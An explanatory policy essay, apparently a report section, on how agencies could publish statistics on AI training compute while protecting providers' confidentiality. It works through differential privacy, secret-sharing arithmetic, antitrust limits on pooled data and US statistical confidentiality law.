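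The department also drew criticism for putting the order into effect immediately and without public comment. Georgetown CCF, a health policy center, wrote in *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026) that it knew of no precedent. According to Brookings' *What's the noise?*, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked whether the department had enough technical evidence and had consulted experts. Jarosz and colleagues say Bureau leaders offered anecdotes but no solid research. They also cite leaked plans for 2030 that give the order as a reason to stop asking about race and ethnicity, a reason they regard as a pretext. According to APDU, even some critics of the 2020 noise oppose the ban.

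### What carries over to compute

The 2020 census is weak evidence that differential privacy would work for AI companies. An average error of 5 people hardly matters in a county of 50,000, but an error of 5 runs would be almost as large as the count of 6 in the invented example's middle band. For the same reason, the ban on noise would harm a compute survey less than it harms the census. Noise large enough to hide Customer 1 makes the GPU-hour total useless at ε = 1, so an agency would have to round or withhold that total anyway. The ban would mainly harm the table of run counts, where noise works much better.

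Visible errors in compute statistics would probably cause complaints too. A developer can compare a published count with its own runs, just as local officials could compare a block's published population with the houses they knew. If one developer did the only run above 10^27 FLOP and the agency published a count of −0.6, that developer would know the figure was wrong. The agency would have to explain before the first release that noise can produce such figures, because a later explanation would sound like an excuse.

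Complaints can also lead an agency to weaken the protection. Between the version with an ε of 4.5 and the final one, the Bureau raised ε by a factor of 4.4. If an agency responded to complaints about run counts by raising ε by the same factor, from 1 to 4.4, rounding the published figure for the top band would give the right count 89% of the time. A competitor that initially thought the run was 50% likely could become almost 99% sure that it had taken place. Providers might reasonably ask for a written maximum for ε before they hand over any data.

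An order like DAO 216-26 could force an agency to break even a written promise. Suppose an agency had promised a lifetime ε of 1 for each run and then had to switch from noise to rounding. In the example with two known runs and a suspected third, the rounded figure shows for certain whether the third run happened, so no finite ε bounds the privacy loss. Confidentiality laws would still apply, but providers would lose the one guarantee they could check with arithmetic. According to Hart, the Bureau has not yet said what method will replace this kind of privacy accounting.

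Congress could prevent such a reversal by writing the method into law, since any conflicting legal provision overrides DAO 216-26. Providers could also insist on noise in their data-sharing agreements, as the dozen states did. But those states supply their records voluntarily, and a provider required by law to report would have much less bargaining power.

The remaining option is for providers to add the noise before they report, which makes the totals noisier but prevents any department from removing the noise later. Even the Census Bureau might be able to publish such figures, because it still allows new products based on internal files that already contain noise, as long as nobody adds more. But the Bureau made that allowance for files it already had, and might not extend it to noise that providers add to new reports.

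## Computing a joint total without providers showing each other their data

Noise that providers add themselves makes the total less accurate. They can instead hide their exact figures from the agency with secure multiparty computation, a family of cryptographic methods for computing a joint result from inputs that the participants never show each other. For a simple total, the arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand.

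### Splitting each figure into random shares

In the invented market, Providers A, B and C sold 640, 270 and 90 million GPU-hours for training. They can add these figures with a method called additive secret sharing. They first agree to calculate modulo 10,000, which means dividing every result by 10,000 and keeping only the remainder. Then they take four steps:

1. Each provider splits its figure into three shares. It draws two of them at random between 0 and 9,999 and chooses the third so that all three add up to its figure, modulo 10,000.
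2. It keeps one share and sends one to each of the other providers.
3. Each provider adds up the three shares it now holds and announces the result.
4. Anyone can add the three announced numbers to get the total.

| Whose figure | Share held by A | Share held by B | Share held by C | Sum, modulo 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3,127 | 8,250 | 9,263 | 640 |
| B | 5,904 | 1,482 | 2,884 | 270 |
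| C | 7,316 | 4,095 | 8,679 | 90 |
| Announced | 6,347 | 3,827 | 826 | 1,000 |

Provider A's three shares add up to 20,640, which leaves a remainder of 640. The announced numbers work the same way:

6,347 + 3,827 + 826 = 11,000, which leaves 1,000

The 8,250 that provider B receives from A is a random number. Even someone with two of A's shares would learn nothing about A's figure, because the third share could be anything from 0 to 9,999, and so could the figure. The providers must choose a modulus larger than any possible total. With a modulus of 10,000, a total of 10,400 million GPU-hours would come out as 400 million.

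### Collusion and cheating

*Reduce to the Max* (2011) describes a similar method for network measurements. It assumes that participants are "honest-but-curious", meaning that they follow the procedure and enter true data, but some may pool what they have seen to work out other participants' figures.

Secret sharing gives such colluders nothing beyond what they could work out from the total and their own sales. If B and C collude, they can subtract their own shares from the 6,347 that A announced, recover A's missing share of 3,127 and calculate that A sold 640. They could get the same answer by subtracting their own sales of 270 and 90 from the total. With ten providers, eight colluders would learn only the other two's combined sales.

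Some simpler methods tolerate less collusion. In Dark Reading's *Multiparty Encryption Allows Companies to Solve Security-Data Conundrum*, Taylor Reynolds of MIT describes how people could total their incomes in two rounds. Each person adds their income plus a large random amount in the first round, then subtracts the random amount in the second. If they pass a running total from person to person, any participant's two neighbors can work out that person's income by combining their totals from both rounds, however large the group is.

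A provider that breaks the rules can also spoil the result. Suppose C waits until A and B have announced 6,347 and 3,827. It adds its own 826 and learns that the total is 1,000. If it then announces 1,326, A and B will get 1,500, and only C will know the true total. To prevent this, each provider can first publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its number, which won't match if it later announces a different one. More complex protocols also let the participants check each other's calculations. But C could still refuse to announce anything, leaving A and B without a total, so an agency might need to legally require providers to take part.

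A larger group of providers could send their shares to a few servers instead of to each other. If the agency, a university and a trade association each ran one server, all three would have to collude to see a provider's figure.

### False figures

None of these protections shows whether a provider entered its true figure. If B enters 170 instead of 270, the total is 900 instead of 1,000, though the calculation is otherwise valid.

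Honest mistakes are also hard to spot. *Orchestrating Collaborative Cybersecurity* (2022) reports that when MIT pooled companies' data on losses from cyberattacks, one firm had formatted its data wrongly. Suppose B reports in thousands of GPU-hours instead of millions and enters 270,000. Dividing this by 10,000 leaves a remainder of 0, so the published total is 730, which looks plausible. An official who could see each provider's figure would notice the error.

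A range proof catches this kind of mistake. In *Prio* (2017), a system for adding up private data, contributors send the servers shares of a proof that their data have the right form. To prove that a number is in range, a contributor can write it in binary and share each digit separately. A's 640 becomes 1010000000. The servers then check, without seeing any digit, that

digit × (digit − 1) = 0

Only 0 and 1 satisfy this equation. Ten binary digits can't represent a number above 1,023, so B could not enter 270,000. It also could not enter 9,900, which has the same effect as −100 modulo 10,000.

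Such checks are fast. With five servers around the world, *Prio* was 5.7 times slower than a system with no privacy protection, while a system using an older kind of proof was 267 times slower. In a test with 434 true-or-false questions, the servers needed less than 2 milliseconds for each submission. If only a few providers reported once a quarter, speed would hardly matter.

But B's false figure of 170 would pass. A provider with something to hide would probably report too little, and a minimum high enough to catch the false figure would reveal roughly how much the provider had sold.

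Audits can help detect false figures. Each provider could publish a fingerprint of its billing records along with its shares, and an auditor could later check a randomly chosen provider's records against both. If auditors checked one of the three providers each quarter and never missed a false figure, they would have an 80% chance of catching a provider that underreported all year. However, the auditor would see the audited provider's exact figure, and would need outside evidence, such as electricity bills, because a provider could falsify its records before making the fingerprint.

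### What the total still reveals

Even with perfect cryptography, a provider can subtract its own figure from the total. B can subtract its 270 and conclude that A sold at most 730, which is 14% above A's true figure. If A and B pool their figures, they learn that C sold exactly 90.

Magrefty's 2024 thesis, *Advancing SCRAM*, used linear programming to show that the MIT system's combined results also revealed sensitive information about individual participants. Magrefty found existing privacy methods inadequate for such small data sets.

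Banks and other financial firms protect their methods as trade secrets, which can hide dangerous risks from regulators. *Privacy-Preserving Methods for Sharing Financial Risk Exposures* (Abbe, Khandani and Lo, 2011) proposes that these firms compute joint statistics without a trusted third party. The proposal, which includes indexes of concentration, would let regulators follow combined measures such as a real-time index of banks' capital.

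A common concentration index is the sum of the squared market shares. For the three invented providers, it is

0.64² + 0.27² + 0.09² = 0.4906

If the providers published this index as well as the total, B could work out both rivals' exact sales. B would know that A and C sold 730 together and could calculate that the squares of their figures add up to 417,700. Only 640 and 90 fit both sums. Rounding the index to 0.49 would hardly help, because B could still place A between 635 and 644.

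### Noise that no provider can subtract

Adding noise limits these inferences, but if one provider drew the noise, that provider could subtract it. The providers can instead draw it jointly. Each enters a secret random number between 0 and 9,999, and the protocol adds these numbers modulo 10,000 without revealing the sum. If even one provider chose its number at random, the sum is random and nobody knows what it is. The protocol then uses a fixed table to convert the sum into noise, and adds that noise to the total before anyone sees it.

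It is simpler for each provider to add noise to its own figure before splitting it into shares. But colluding providers know their own noise and can subtract it, so the remaining noise must be enough to protect the others. For example, hiding any difference of up to 100 million GPU-hours in one provider's sales at ε = 1 takes noise with a standard deviation of 141 million GPU-hours. The next table shows how much noise the published total would contain in this example.

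| How the three providers add noise | Standard deviation, in millions of GPU-hours | Whom it protects A against |
|---|---|---|
| They draw it jointly | 141 | B and C, even if they collude |
| Each adds half the required variance | 173 | B or C acting alone |
| Each adds the full noise | 245 | B and C, even if they collude |

Joint noise therefore gives the most accurate total, but requires more complicated software that somebody has to check. The noise would protect C well, because even if A and B colluded, they could hardly tell whether C had sold 90 million GPU-hours or none. It would protect A less, because it is too small to hide all of A's sales. Hiding them would take noise with a standard deviation of 905 million GPU-hours, which would make the total useless.

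### Wage gaps, tax records and cyberattacks

Organizations have used multiparty computation on real data for years, though *PETs in Practice*, from Britain's Open Data Institute, notes that documented cases are still relatively rare. The institute studied a project in Boston, where the Boston Women's Workforce Council, a council of employers, measures gender and racial wage gaps every two years. The council explains in *Ensuring Secure and Private Data Analysis* that employers submit encrypted payroll data on their full-time staff and that it sees only the combined figures. Software from Boston University splits each employer's data into pieces and masks them with random numbers.

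Boston University's *Addressing the Gender & Racial Wage Gaps with Data Science* reports that one round covered 156,000 employees, or 14% of the Greater Boston workforce. The university's *The Boston Women's Workforce Council Finds a 30% Decline* (2023) reports that the gender wage gap had fallen by 30% by the 2023 round. Employers joined by choice, so part of any change may come from which employers took part.

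Massachusetts has since used the method for wage data that companies must report by law (Boston University, *BU Data Platform Will Help Massachusetts Track, and Work to Close*). This is a useful precedent for a compulsory compute survey, but a total across many employers reveals much less about each one than a total across three providers.

*Students and Taxes* (Bogdanov, Kamm and colleagues, 2016) describes how statisticians in Estonia used the technology in 2015 to link education records with tax records. They were studying whether students who worked during university were less likely to graduate on time. Under the previous method, the tax board merged the two sets of records and removed every group with fewer than three people. In a 2014 test, this excluded 54% of master's students and 78% of PhD students (Bogdanov, 2015).

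The new system linked and analyzed the records under cryptographic protection, so the statisticians didn't have to drop those students. According to *Students and Taxes*, Estonia's data-protection inspectorate accepted the system after a lengthy review, and the tax board helped audit the code. The data owners, the server operators and the statistician also signed contracts.

Linking accounts across providers could count a customer that rents from several of them only once, which adding up each provider's customer count can't do. Suppose Customer 1 rented 400 million GPU-hours from A and 200 million from B. A joint computation could match the two accounts and count one customer with 600 million, without revealing to either provider that its customer also used a rival. It could combine the pieces of a split training run in the same way. But providers would need a common identifier for each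 customer, like the personal codes in the Estonian records, and a customer that also rented through an undisclosed subsidiary would still be counted as two.

MIT's SCRAM system is closer to a compute survey because its participants were a few large companies with secrets to protect. Each company encrypted data on its defenses and its losses from cyberattacks over two years. A central server computed the totals without decrypting the data, and every company then had to use its own key to unlock the result. MIT News' *Helping companies prioritize their cybersecurity investments* reports seven companies and 50 incidents, while Dark Reading reports six and 49. Failures in keeping and checking system logs were linked to the largest losses, almost $6 million.

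In the first version of SCRAM, companies typed their data into computers that were cut off from the internet, and the system could only count and add, as *Orchestrating Collaborative Cybersecurity* points out. That would be enough for a GPU-hour total. Recruiting was harder, because many companies wanted to see the first results before contributing, according to Help Net Security's *Which cybersecurity failures cost companies the most*. SCRAM's developers expected a larger sample to make the results less likely to reveal the size of a single loss. They later used the system with 84 municipalities, and Weitzner (2024) presents the results in *Why Cyber Risk Measurement and Modeling Matters*. A survey of frontier AI training can't grow in this way, because probably fewer than ten providers can host such training.

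### Antitrust limits on pooled data

Cryptography can hide each provider's sales, but antitrust authorities also worry about what competitors do with the result. The US government sued Agri Stats, which collected data from competing meat processors and sold them detailed reports. According to the complaint, printed in the Federal Register's *United States et al. v. Agri Stats, Inc* (2026), processors used the reports to raise prices and restrict output. In 2009, the head of one chicken company told investors that it made no sense for his company to produce more because Agri Stats data showed his competitors had no plans to.

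Compute providers could use a total in the same way. If A saw that B and C's combined sales had stayed at 360 million GPU-hours for several quarters while demand rose, it might decide it could safely raise prices or delay a new data center.

American companies once had a fairly clear rule for sharing such data. Under a "safety zone", the government would normally not challenge a survey if a third party ran it, at least five companies contributed to each figure, none accounted for more than 25% of it, and the data were more than three months old. The rule was written for health care, but companies in other industries relied on it too, as the American Action Forum's *AI, Algorithmic Pricing, and Information Exchanges* explains. The government withdrew the rule in 2023. A senior Justice Department official had called the guidance "outdated", according to Arnold & Porter's *Crying Fowl* (2026).

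No general rule has replaced it. In December 2024, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) also withdrew their broader guidelines on collaboration between competitors. In February 2026 they asked for comments on new guidance, and the FTC listed data sharing among the possible subjects. The agencies were still working on the guidance in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

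The Justice Department's proposed settlement with Agri Stats from May 2026 is the best indication of the department's current view. The law firm Arnold & Porter calls it the department's most detailed statement so far on this kind of data sharing. The next table compares the settlement's limits with the old safety zone.

| Rule | Fewest contributors | Largest share | Age of data | Invented total, with three providers and a largest share of 64% |
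|---|---|---|---|---|
| Former safety zone | 5 | 25% | More than three months | Fails |
| Proposed Agri Stats judgment | 3 | 70% | At least 45 days on average, or 90 days for production decisions | Passes the tests of number and share |

The judgment would apply only to Agri Stats, so other companies can't treat its limits as a new safety zone. It would also stop Agri Stats from reporting any sales data, according to the law firm WSGR, and a total of GPU-hours sold might count as sales data. The limits also don't protect trade secrets very well, since the invented total meets them even though B can estimate A's sales to within 14%.

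The case also suggests that a compute total should be public. The government objected that Agri Stats had refused to give its reports to the processors' customers, and the judgment would require it to offer most of its information for public sale. The Justice Department said that a subsidiary's price reports were not the focus of the case because they were less detailed and available to all interested parties. The complaint also argued that Agri Stats's audits of the data had reduced distrust among competitors and made it easier for them to coordinate. An agency that audited providers' figures could raise the same problem, because the audits would make the total more reliable for rivals as well as for officials.

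The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors set no minimum number of contributors or maximum share. The Commission considers aggregated data less risky when readers can't easily trace them to one company. But it cautions that even aggregated data can help companies collude in a very small and stable market, which the market for frontier training could be.

AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption so they can slow development together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson has questioned their sincerity (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). In November 2026, contributors to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) were still debating whether existing law allows such cooperation.

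A compute survey doesn't require anyone to slow down, so it should need much less legal protection than an agreed pause. The risk would rise if companies used the total to check that rivals were keeping to a private agreement, because cartels use shared data this way. The risk would be lowest if a law required providers to report and the agency alone decided what to publish, since the providers would then have no agreement among themselves to share data.

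## Laws that keep statistical data out of enforcement

A law requiring providers to report would lower the antitrust risk, but it would also give the government their figures. Providers would want to know whether a regulator or prosecutor could use those figures against them or their customers. A statistical firewall is a legal bar on such use. It goes further than ordinary confidentiality, under which federal employees can go to prison for leaking trade secrets they learn at work, but a regulator can still use a company's secrets to build a case against it.

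### The two main American laws

The broader law is the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act (CIPSEA). Congress first passed it in 2002, and the current version, from 2018, is in Title 44 of the U.S. Code. It applies when an agency collects data exclusively for statistical purposes and pledges to keep them confidential. The agency's staff may then use the data only for statistics, and the agency may not disclose them in identifiable form for any other use unless the respondent consents and the head of the agency approves.

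The U.S. Code defines a statistical purpose as describing, estimating or analyzing the characteristics of groups "without identifying the individuals or organizations that comprise such groups." Nonstatistical purposes include any regulatory, law-enforcement or judicial use of identifiable data that affects the rights, privileges or benefits of a particular respondent.

Suppose Provider A's confidential return shows that Customer 1 did the hypothetical run above 10^27 FLOP, which Customer 1 had illegally failed to report to the AI regulator. The statistical agency may count the run in its table. But an official who deliberately told the regulator whose run it was could get up to five years in prison, a fine of up to $250,000, or both. Customer 1 has this protection even though Provider A filed the return, because the act's definition of a respondent includes the subject of the information.

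Data are in identifiable form if someone can reasonably infer the respondent's identity "by either direct or indirect means." A table that let Customer 2 work out Customer 1's use could therefore break the pledge, so testing cells for dominance also helps an agency obey the law.

One exception allows the agency to give a return to prosecutors if the return is false and another law punishes false statistical reports. Provider B could therefore face prosecution if it reported 170 million GPU-hours instead of the true 270 million, although nobody could have used the true figure against it.

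An older law, section 9 of Title 13, protects census data. According to the Census Bureau's *Title 13*, the Bureau may use returns only for statistics, and it may not publish figures that identify a business or let anyone except sworn staff examine individual reports. Staff who disclose protected information can get up to five years in prison. This penalty explicitly covers former employees, while CIPSEA's wording is less clear about whether its penalty does.

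### Who can give the pledge

Any executive agency, including an export-control or AI-safety office, can give the CIPSEA pledge. But the office would have to collect the data exclusively for statistics, so it couldn't also search the responses for violations. To collect data for enforcement as well, it would need a separate survey, preferably with different staff.

Such an office would also have less outside help, because only agencies that the White House budget office has designated as statistical can appoint researchers and contractors as agents under the act. To qualify, an agency must do predominantly statistical work, so an office that grants export licenses would almost certainly not qualify.

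| Who collects the compute data | Can it use a return against a firm? | Can it appoint outside agents under CIPSEA? |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, under Title 13 or CIPSEA | No | Yes |
| Another designated statistical agency, with a pledge | No | Yes |
| Export-control or AI-safety office, with a pledge | No | No, unless designated as statistical |
| Export-control or AI-safety office, without a pledge | Yes, if its own laws allow it | No |

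An export-control office would probably face pressure to share its data. The Department of Justice's *Memorandum Opinion for the Counsel for Intelligence Policy* (1981) addressed whether the Commerce Secretary could approve the routine disclosure of export-control information to law-enforcement and intelligence agencies. A compute survey run by the same office would need a clear confidentiality pledge from the start, because providers might otherwise assume that those agencies would receive their returns.

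### Wartime access to census records

Congress first protected businesses' census returns in 1909, according to *Federal Statistical Confidentiality and Business Data* (Anderson and Seltzer, 2009), a history based on government archives. The protection didn't cover individuals' returns, which officials used during the First World War to find men who had not registered for the draft. In 1929 Congress extended the protection to individuals.

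Congress suspended this protection in March 1942 through the Second War Powers Act, which let the Commerce Secretary give any record in the department to any agency that requested it for the conduct of the war. The act covered records "now or hereafter" in the department's possession, so it overrode promises that the Census Bureau had already made. Agencies made at least 31 requests in the first 96 days after the president issued rules for sharing the records. In documented requests from the war years, agencies asked for company mailing lists and production figures for individual plants.

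The best-known victims were Japanese Americans. In early 1942 the Bureau supplied the army with counts of Japanese Americans by small area, which helped the army plan their forced removal from the West Coast. The counts contained no names, so census law didn't forbid sharing them. The Bureau long denied that it had also disclosed individual records, but in a separate 2007 paper Seltzer and Anderson documented that it gave the Secret Service the names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area in 1943. A provision of the Second War Powers Act made that disclosure lawful. Congress let the provision lapse in 1947, and the 1929 rules applied again.

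### Oil companies and the St. Regis case

Another law from 1942, the Federal Reports Act, caused problems for longer. Congress wanted to spare businesses from answering the same questions twice, so it let an agency share confidential data with any other agency that had its own power to demand the data, backed by criminal penalties. Statisticians thought this rule was for sharing data among themselves. The Justice Department argued that the rule covered it too, because it could subpoena the same data.

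In 1957 the Justice Department wanted the Bureau of Mines' files on oil companies, which it suspected of fixing prices during the Suez crisis. The companies had reported voluntarily, on a form that let them refuse disclosure to anyone except defense agencies. The Bureau's director objected, but his superiors at the Interior Department gave prosecutors access. An official in the president's budget office wrote that the fewer people knew about the disclosure, the better, because publicity would damage the statistical system. A grand jury indicted 29 companies in 1958, and a judge acquitted them in 1960. Anderson and Seltzer found no evidence that the dispute over the files had played a part in the trial.

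Title 13 protected the returns held by the Census Bureau, so investigators sought the copies that companies kept. The FTC was investigating acquisitions by the St. Regis Paper Company and demanded the company's file copies of its census reports. The company refused. The census form had promised that the report "cannot be used for purposes of taxation, investigation or regulation."

In *St. Regis Paper Co. v. United States* (1961), the U.S. Supreme Court sided with the FTC by six votes to three. The majority held that section 9 restricted only the officials who received the reports and did not make the information itself secret. It added that the FTC could have made the company supply the same facts from its own records. The company also owed $100 for each day it had defied the FTC's orders, or roughly $57,000 in all. In dissent, Justice Hugo Black wrote that the government had promised protection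 against investigation in general and should not avoid that commitment through "picayunish haggling over the scope of its promise."

Ten months later, the U.S. Congress (1962) amended section 9. Since then, no other agency may demand a company's copies of its census reports, and nobody may use them as evidence without the company's consent.

CIPSEA has no equivalent provision. If another agency ran a compute survey under a CIPSEA pledge, a court could apply the reasoning of *St. Regis* and let investigators obtain the provider's own copy of its return. Neither law protects the billing records the provider used to prepare the return, so a regulator with the power to demand those records can still do so if it knows which provider to ask.

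### Energy and education data

The Energy Information Administration (EIA), whose data-center survey is a possible model for compute statistics, had a similar dispute with prosecutors. In *Shell Oil Co. v. Dept. of Energy* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear energy companies' objections to the release of their data to antitrust enforcers. The EIA required 27 companies to answer about 7,200 requests for information about nearly every aspect of their finances. Justice Lewis Powell, who wanted to hear the case, warned that this power should not become "a blanket discovery authority" for the Justice Department and the FTC.

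When oil prices rose in 1989 and 1990, the Justice Department investigated the oil companies and asked the EIA for each company's figures. The EIA refused, believing that its role as a statistical agency protected the data. The department at first closed its investigation without them, but in March 1991 its lawyers concluded that the Federal Energy Administration Act required the EIA to hand over company-specific data, as the EIA has acknowledged.

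Congress has since closed this gap for some data. According to the U.S. Code, CIPSEA stops several older energy laws from allowing nonstatistical disclosure of identifiable data, but only if the EIA collected the data under a pledge and designated it as exclusively statistical. If the EIA collected data-center figures without the pledge, providers could still face the problem that oil companies faced in 1991.

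Congress also weakened the protection of education statistics after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The Patriot Act let the Attorney General seek a court order in terrorism investigations for individual records held by the National Center for Education Statistics. Congress kept this exception in an education law in 2002, the same year it passed CIPSEA. Congress might well make a similar exception for compute data after a serious AI incident, when investigators would most want to know who had trained which models.

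### Do firms report more truthfully?

Under these laws, the government agrees not to use a firm's answers against that firm and expects more truthful answers in return. As a result, the agency with the best information about large training runs may learn of a violation and not be allowed to report it.

Some evidence for the bargain comes from the enforcers. Ed Goldfield, a Census Bureau official in the 1950s, recalled telling FTC investigators to copy the census form, put the FTC's name on it and send it to the companies. They replied that companies would have filled out the Bureau's form honestly because of its guarantee, but would not testify against themselves to the FTC. This suggests the investigators believed the firewall made companies more honest, even as they tried to get around it. But Goldfield told the story in 1991, more than 30 years later, and he had been on the other side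 of the dispute.

In June 1961, while the Supreme Court was considering the St. Regis case, Census Director Richard Scammon wrote that the Bureau no longer had reports from some of the largest companies in a few basic statistical series. He blamed the lawsuits over file copies and also saw companies growing more reluctant to report voluntarily. The letter is contemporaneous evidence, but Scammon was trying to persuade the Justice Department to stop issuing subpoenas. Congress later stated in CIPSEA that declining trust makes statistics less accurate and complete, but it did not quantify the effect.

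None of this evidence measures how much more truthfully firms report when a firewall protects their data. A good test would give similar firms different promises about how their data will be used, or compare confidential returns with audited records. The history by Anderson and Seltzer contains no such comparison, so the claim that a firewall would improve compute data rests on plausible reasoning and officials' experience.

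The reasoning is strongest for a voluntary survey of a concentrated market. The director of the Bureau of Mines warned that if a single large oil company stopped cooperating, his statistics would be worthless. In the invented market, if Provider A refused to take part, the survey's total would be 360 million GPU-hours instead of 1,000 million. A legal duty to report would solve that problem but wouldn't guarantee honest answers.

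Unlike the paper and oil companies, compute providers also report largely on their customers. A provider that has broken no rule has less reason to lie, although it may fear losing a customer whose run is investigated. An operator that trains its own models has the same motive to hide a violation as any other developer, so a firewall would probably improve its answers more than those of a company that only rents out chips.

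Emanuel Celler, who chaired the House Judiciary Committee in 1962, thought prosecutors should have any evidence of an antitrust violation that the Census Bureau held. He did not want law enforcement to become a game of "blind man's buff" between departments. The FTC had complained in 1953 that the Bureau's secrecy forced it to collect facts the Bureau already had.

The usual reply to Celler's objection is that enforcers can get the facts themselves. In a note on the St. Regis case, Chief Justice Earl Warren wrote that the FTC could find the information through "spade work." That worked for the FTC because it already had a suspect and broad powers to demand documents. An AI regulator might have neither, and a secret training run could do more harm than an illegal merger. The objection is therefore stronger for compute than it was for paper manufacturers, unless developers or providers also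 have to report the largest runs directly to a regulator.

### Europe and freedom of information

The European Union has a similar restriction in Regulation 223/2009, its main law on official statistics. When Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, or a national statistical authority obtains confidential data exclusively for European statistics, it may use the data only for statistical purposes unless the firm has unambiguously agreed to another use. Penalties for officials who break this rule depend largely on national law.

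Eurostat and the AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, are both part of the European Commission. If Eurostat ran a compute survey, the AI Office still couldn't use the returns in an investigation. The AI Office could use figures it had collected with its own powers under the AI Act, so companies would need to know which of the two was requesting their data.

Competitors and journalists can also use freedom-of-information laws to obtain company data. CIPSEA treats releasing data under the US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) as a nonstatistical purpose, so an agency must refuse requests for data it collected under a CIPSEA confidentiality pledge. Title 13 has a similar effect. In *Baldrige v. Shapiro* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that local governments couldn't use either FOIA or a lawsuit to obtain the Census Bureau's address lists.

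Without a pledge, an American agency can still withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information, but it may have to defend that decision in court. EU institutions can also refuse to release documents that would harm a company's commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. Someone requesting data on a dangerous training run could make a serious case that there is one. These exemptions keep data from the public but don't stop a regulator from using the data it holds.

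### Repeal, political pressure and the use of totals

Congress can remove the firewall at any time. Any later law inconsistent with CIPSEA overrides it, and the act of 1942 shows that Congress can lift the protection on data that firms have already supplied. Congressional committees can also obtain data for statistical purposes, including to oversee an agency's statistical work.

An agency can limit how much data it could be forced to hand over by deleting firms' returns once it has checked and published its totals. In the 1920s, Ethelbert Stewart, the commissioner of labor statistics, reportedly faced a congressional threat to subpoena data on individual carmakers. "You do, and I'll burn them first," he replied. If providers use secure multiparty computation to calculate the total, the agency never holds their individual figures, so it can't be made to hand them over.

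Political leaders can also weaken the separation between statistics and enforcement by replacing the agency's head. Census Director William Lane Austin opposed a proposal to open census records to defense and intelligence agencies, and the Roosevelt administration forced him to retire in 1941. His successor, J. C. Capt, arranged to revive the proposal within days of being confirmed.

Recent events at the Census Bureau have raised similar worries. According to NPR's *Warren demands Trump officials explain removing a ban on interference in census*, the Commerce Department removed a ban on political interference from its scientific integrity policy in August 2026, a day after the Bureau released a report on voting by noncitizens. The report's authors had links to the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials. Data and election experts called the report's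 claims questionable. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the department to explain the policy change.

In September, TPM relayed a Wired report that several members of the same think tank were on the Bureau's staff and had access to sensitive data. At least two had helped write the report on noncitizens. The Bureau had also put political appointees on an internal research committee that had previously been apolitical.

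Neither account alleges that anyone gave identifiable records to prosecutors, so they don't show a breach of Title 13. The law keeps out people who haven't taken the oath, but the accounts suggest that political leaders can influence who takes it. Producing a report about noncitizens as a group can also count as a statistical purpose, whatever the report is meant to achieve. A provider deciding whether to trust a compute survey would therefore have to consider both what the law forbids the agency's staff to do and who can hire them.

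Sharing staff could let confidential survey data influence enforcement in a less visible way. Few officials understand large AI clusters, so the same experts might work on both a compute survey and export controls. Someone who knew from a confidential return that Customer 1 had done the largest run couldn't easily forget it when choosing which company to inspect. The bar on nonstatistical use would apply, but CIPSEA's criminal penalty covers disclosure to someone else, so an official who told nobody might escape it. Such misuse would also be very hard to prove, because the official would need only a plausible public reason for the inspection. Separate teams, and a waiting period before staff move from the survey to enforcement, would reduce this risk.

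Finally, enforcers can use published totals to choose their targets. Suppose the total for training in the South rose from 200 to 500 million GPU-hours in one quarter, and only one data center there was known to have expanded. A regulator could demand that operator's billing records without seeing its survey return. The operator might argue that the statistical agency had published its data in identifiable form, since readers could infer where the increase came from. If several data centers had expanded, this argument would be much weaker, but the regulator could still investigate all of them.

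The army used census counts this way in 1942, and a rule that protects only individual returns would not have prevented it. An agency can make such targeting harder by leaving out regional detail or publishing it later. If the Census Bureau ran the survey, it would have to rely on those methods and rounding, because DAO 216-26 forbids it from adding noise.

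## How data-center energy surveys collect facility data and publish totals

Data-center energy surveys are the closest working model for a compute survey. The European Union collects energy figures from individual data centers but publishes only totals and averages. In the United States, the Energy Information Administration (EIA) plans to start a similar survey in 2027. Many of the operators that would report GPU-hours also have to answer these energy surveys.

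During the 1973 oil embargo, the US government depended on figures that energy companies supplied voluntarily. Congress created a national system of energy statistics afterward. Maksimov (2026), in *Information Is Power*, sees a similar gap in data on data centers today. The usual figure for US data centers' electricity use, about 176 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2023, is an estimate by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026). Maksimov cites a 2024 review of thirteen major operators of AI data centers, in which only Google disclosed how much electricity its AI hardware used. Most of the largest cloud companies publish a single company-wide figure, which for Amazon could include grocery stores.

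### From crypto miners to voluntary pilots

The EIA made its first attempt in 2024, when it used emergency authority to survey cryptocurrency miners, whose computers earn digital coins by doing calculations around the clock. The EIA halted the survey after two mining companies sued, calling it rushed and invasive, according to Reuters' *US will roll out pilot surveys to track energy use by data centers*.

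The agency tried again with three voluntary pilot studies, announced on March 25, 2026 (EIA, 2026). They used online questionnaires in Texas and Washington state and interviews in Northern Virginia and Washington, DC. The agency had identified 196 companies with data centers in those areas and asked each to report on at least one site. The questions covered electricity use, energy sources, servers and cooling. Because companies could choose which sites to report on, the answers were better suited to testing the questions than to estimating a total.

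On the same day, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Josh Hawley asked the EIA for a mandatory annual survey. In their letter (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026), they requested data on hourly, annual and peak electricity use, the prices operators paid, and a comparison between AI servers and ordinary cloud computing. They also asked the EIA to publish the information. One of their aims was to check whether seven technology companies were keeping a pledge, signed that month, to pay for the power they needed.

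In its April 9 reply, EIA (2026) said it planned to develop a mandatory survey after a second round of pilots in at least three more states. It expected to finish both rounds by September 30. The senator's office announced the reply under the title *Warren, Hawley Secure Mandatory Energy Use Reporting Requirements for Data Centers* (2026). The title went further than the EIA had, since no company was yet legally required to report anything.

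### Form EIA-872

The EIA proposed the national survey, Form EIA-872, in the Federal Register on November 27, 2026. The following terms come from Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026), which describes the notice.

| Feature | Proposed survey |
|---|---|
| Sites covered | US data centers designed for at least 1 megawatt (MW) of IT equipment |
| Expected respondents | 1,400 |
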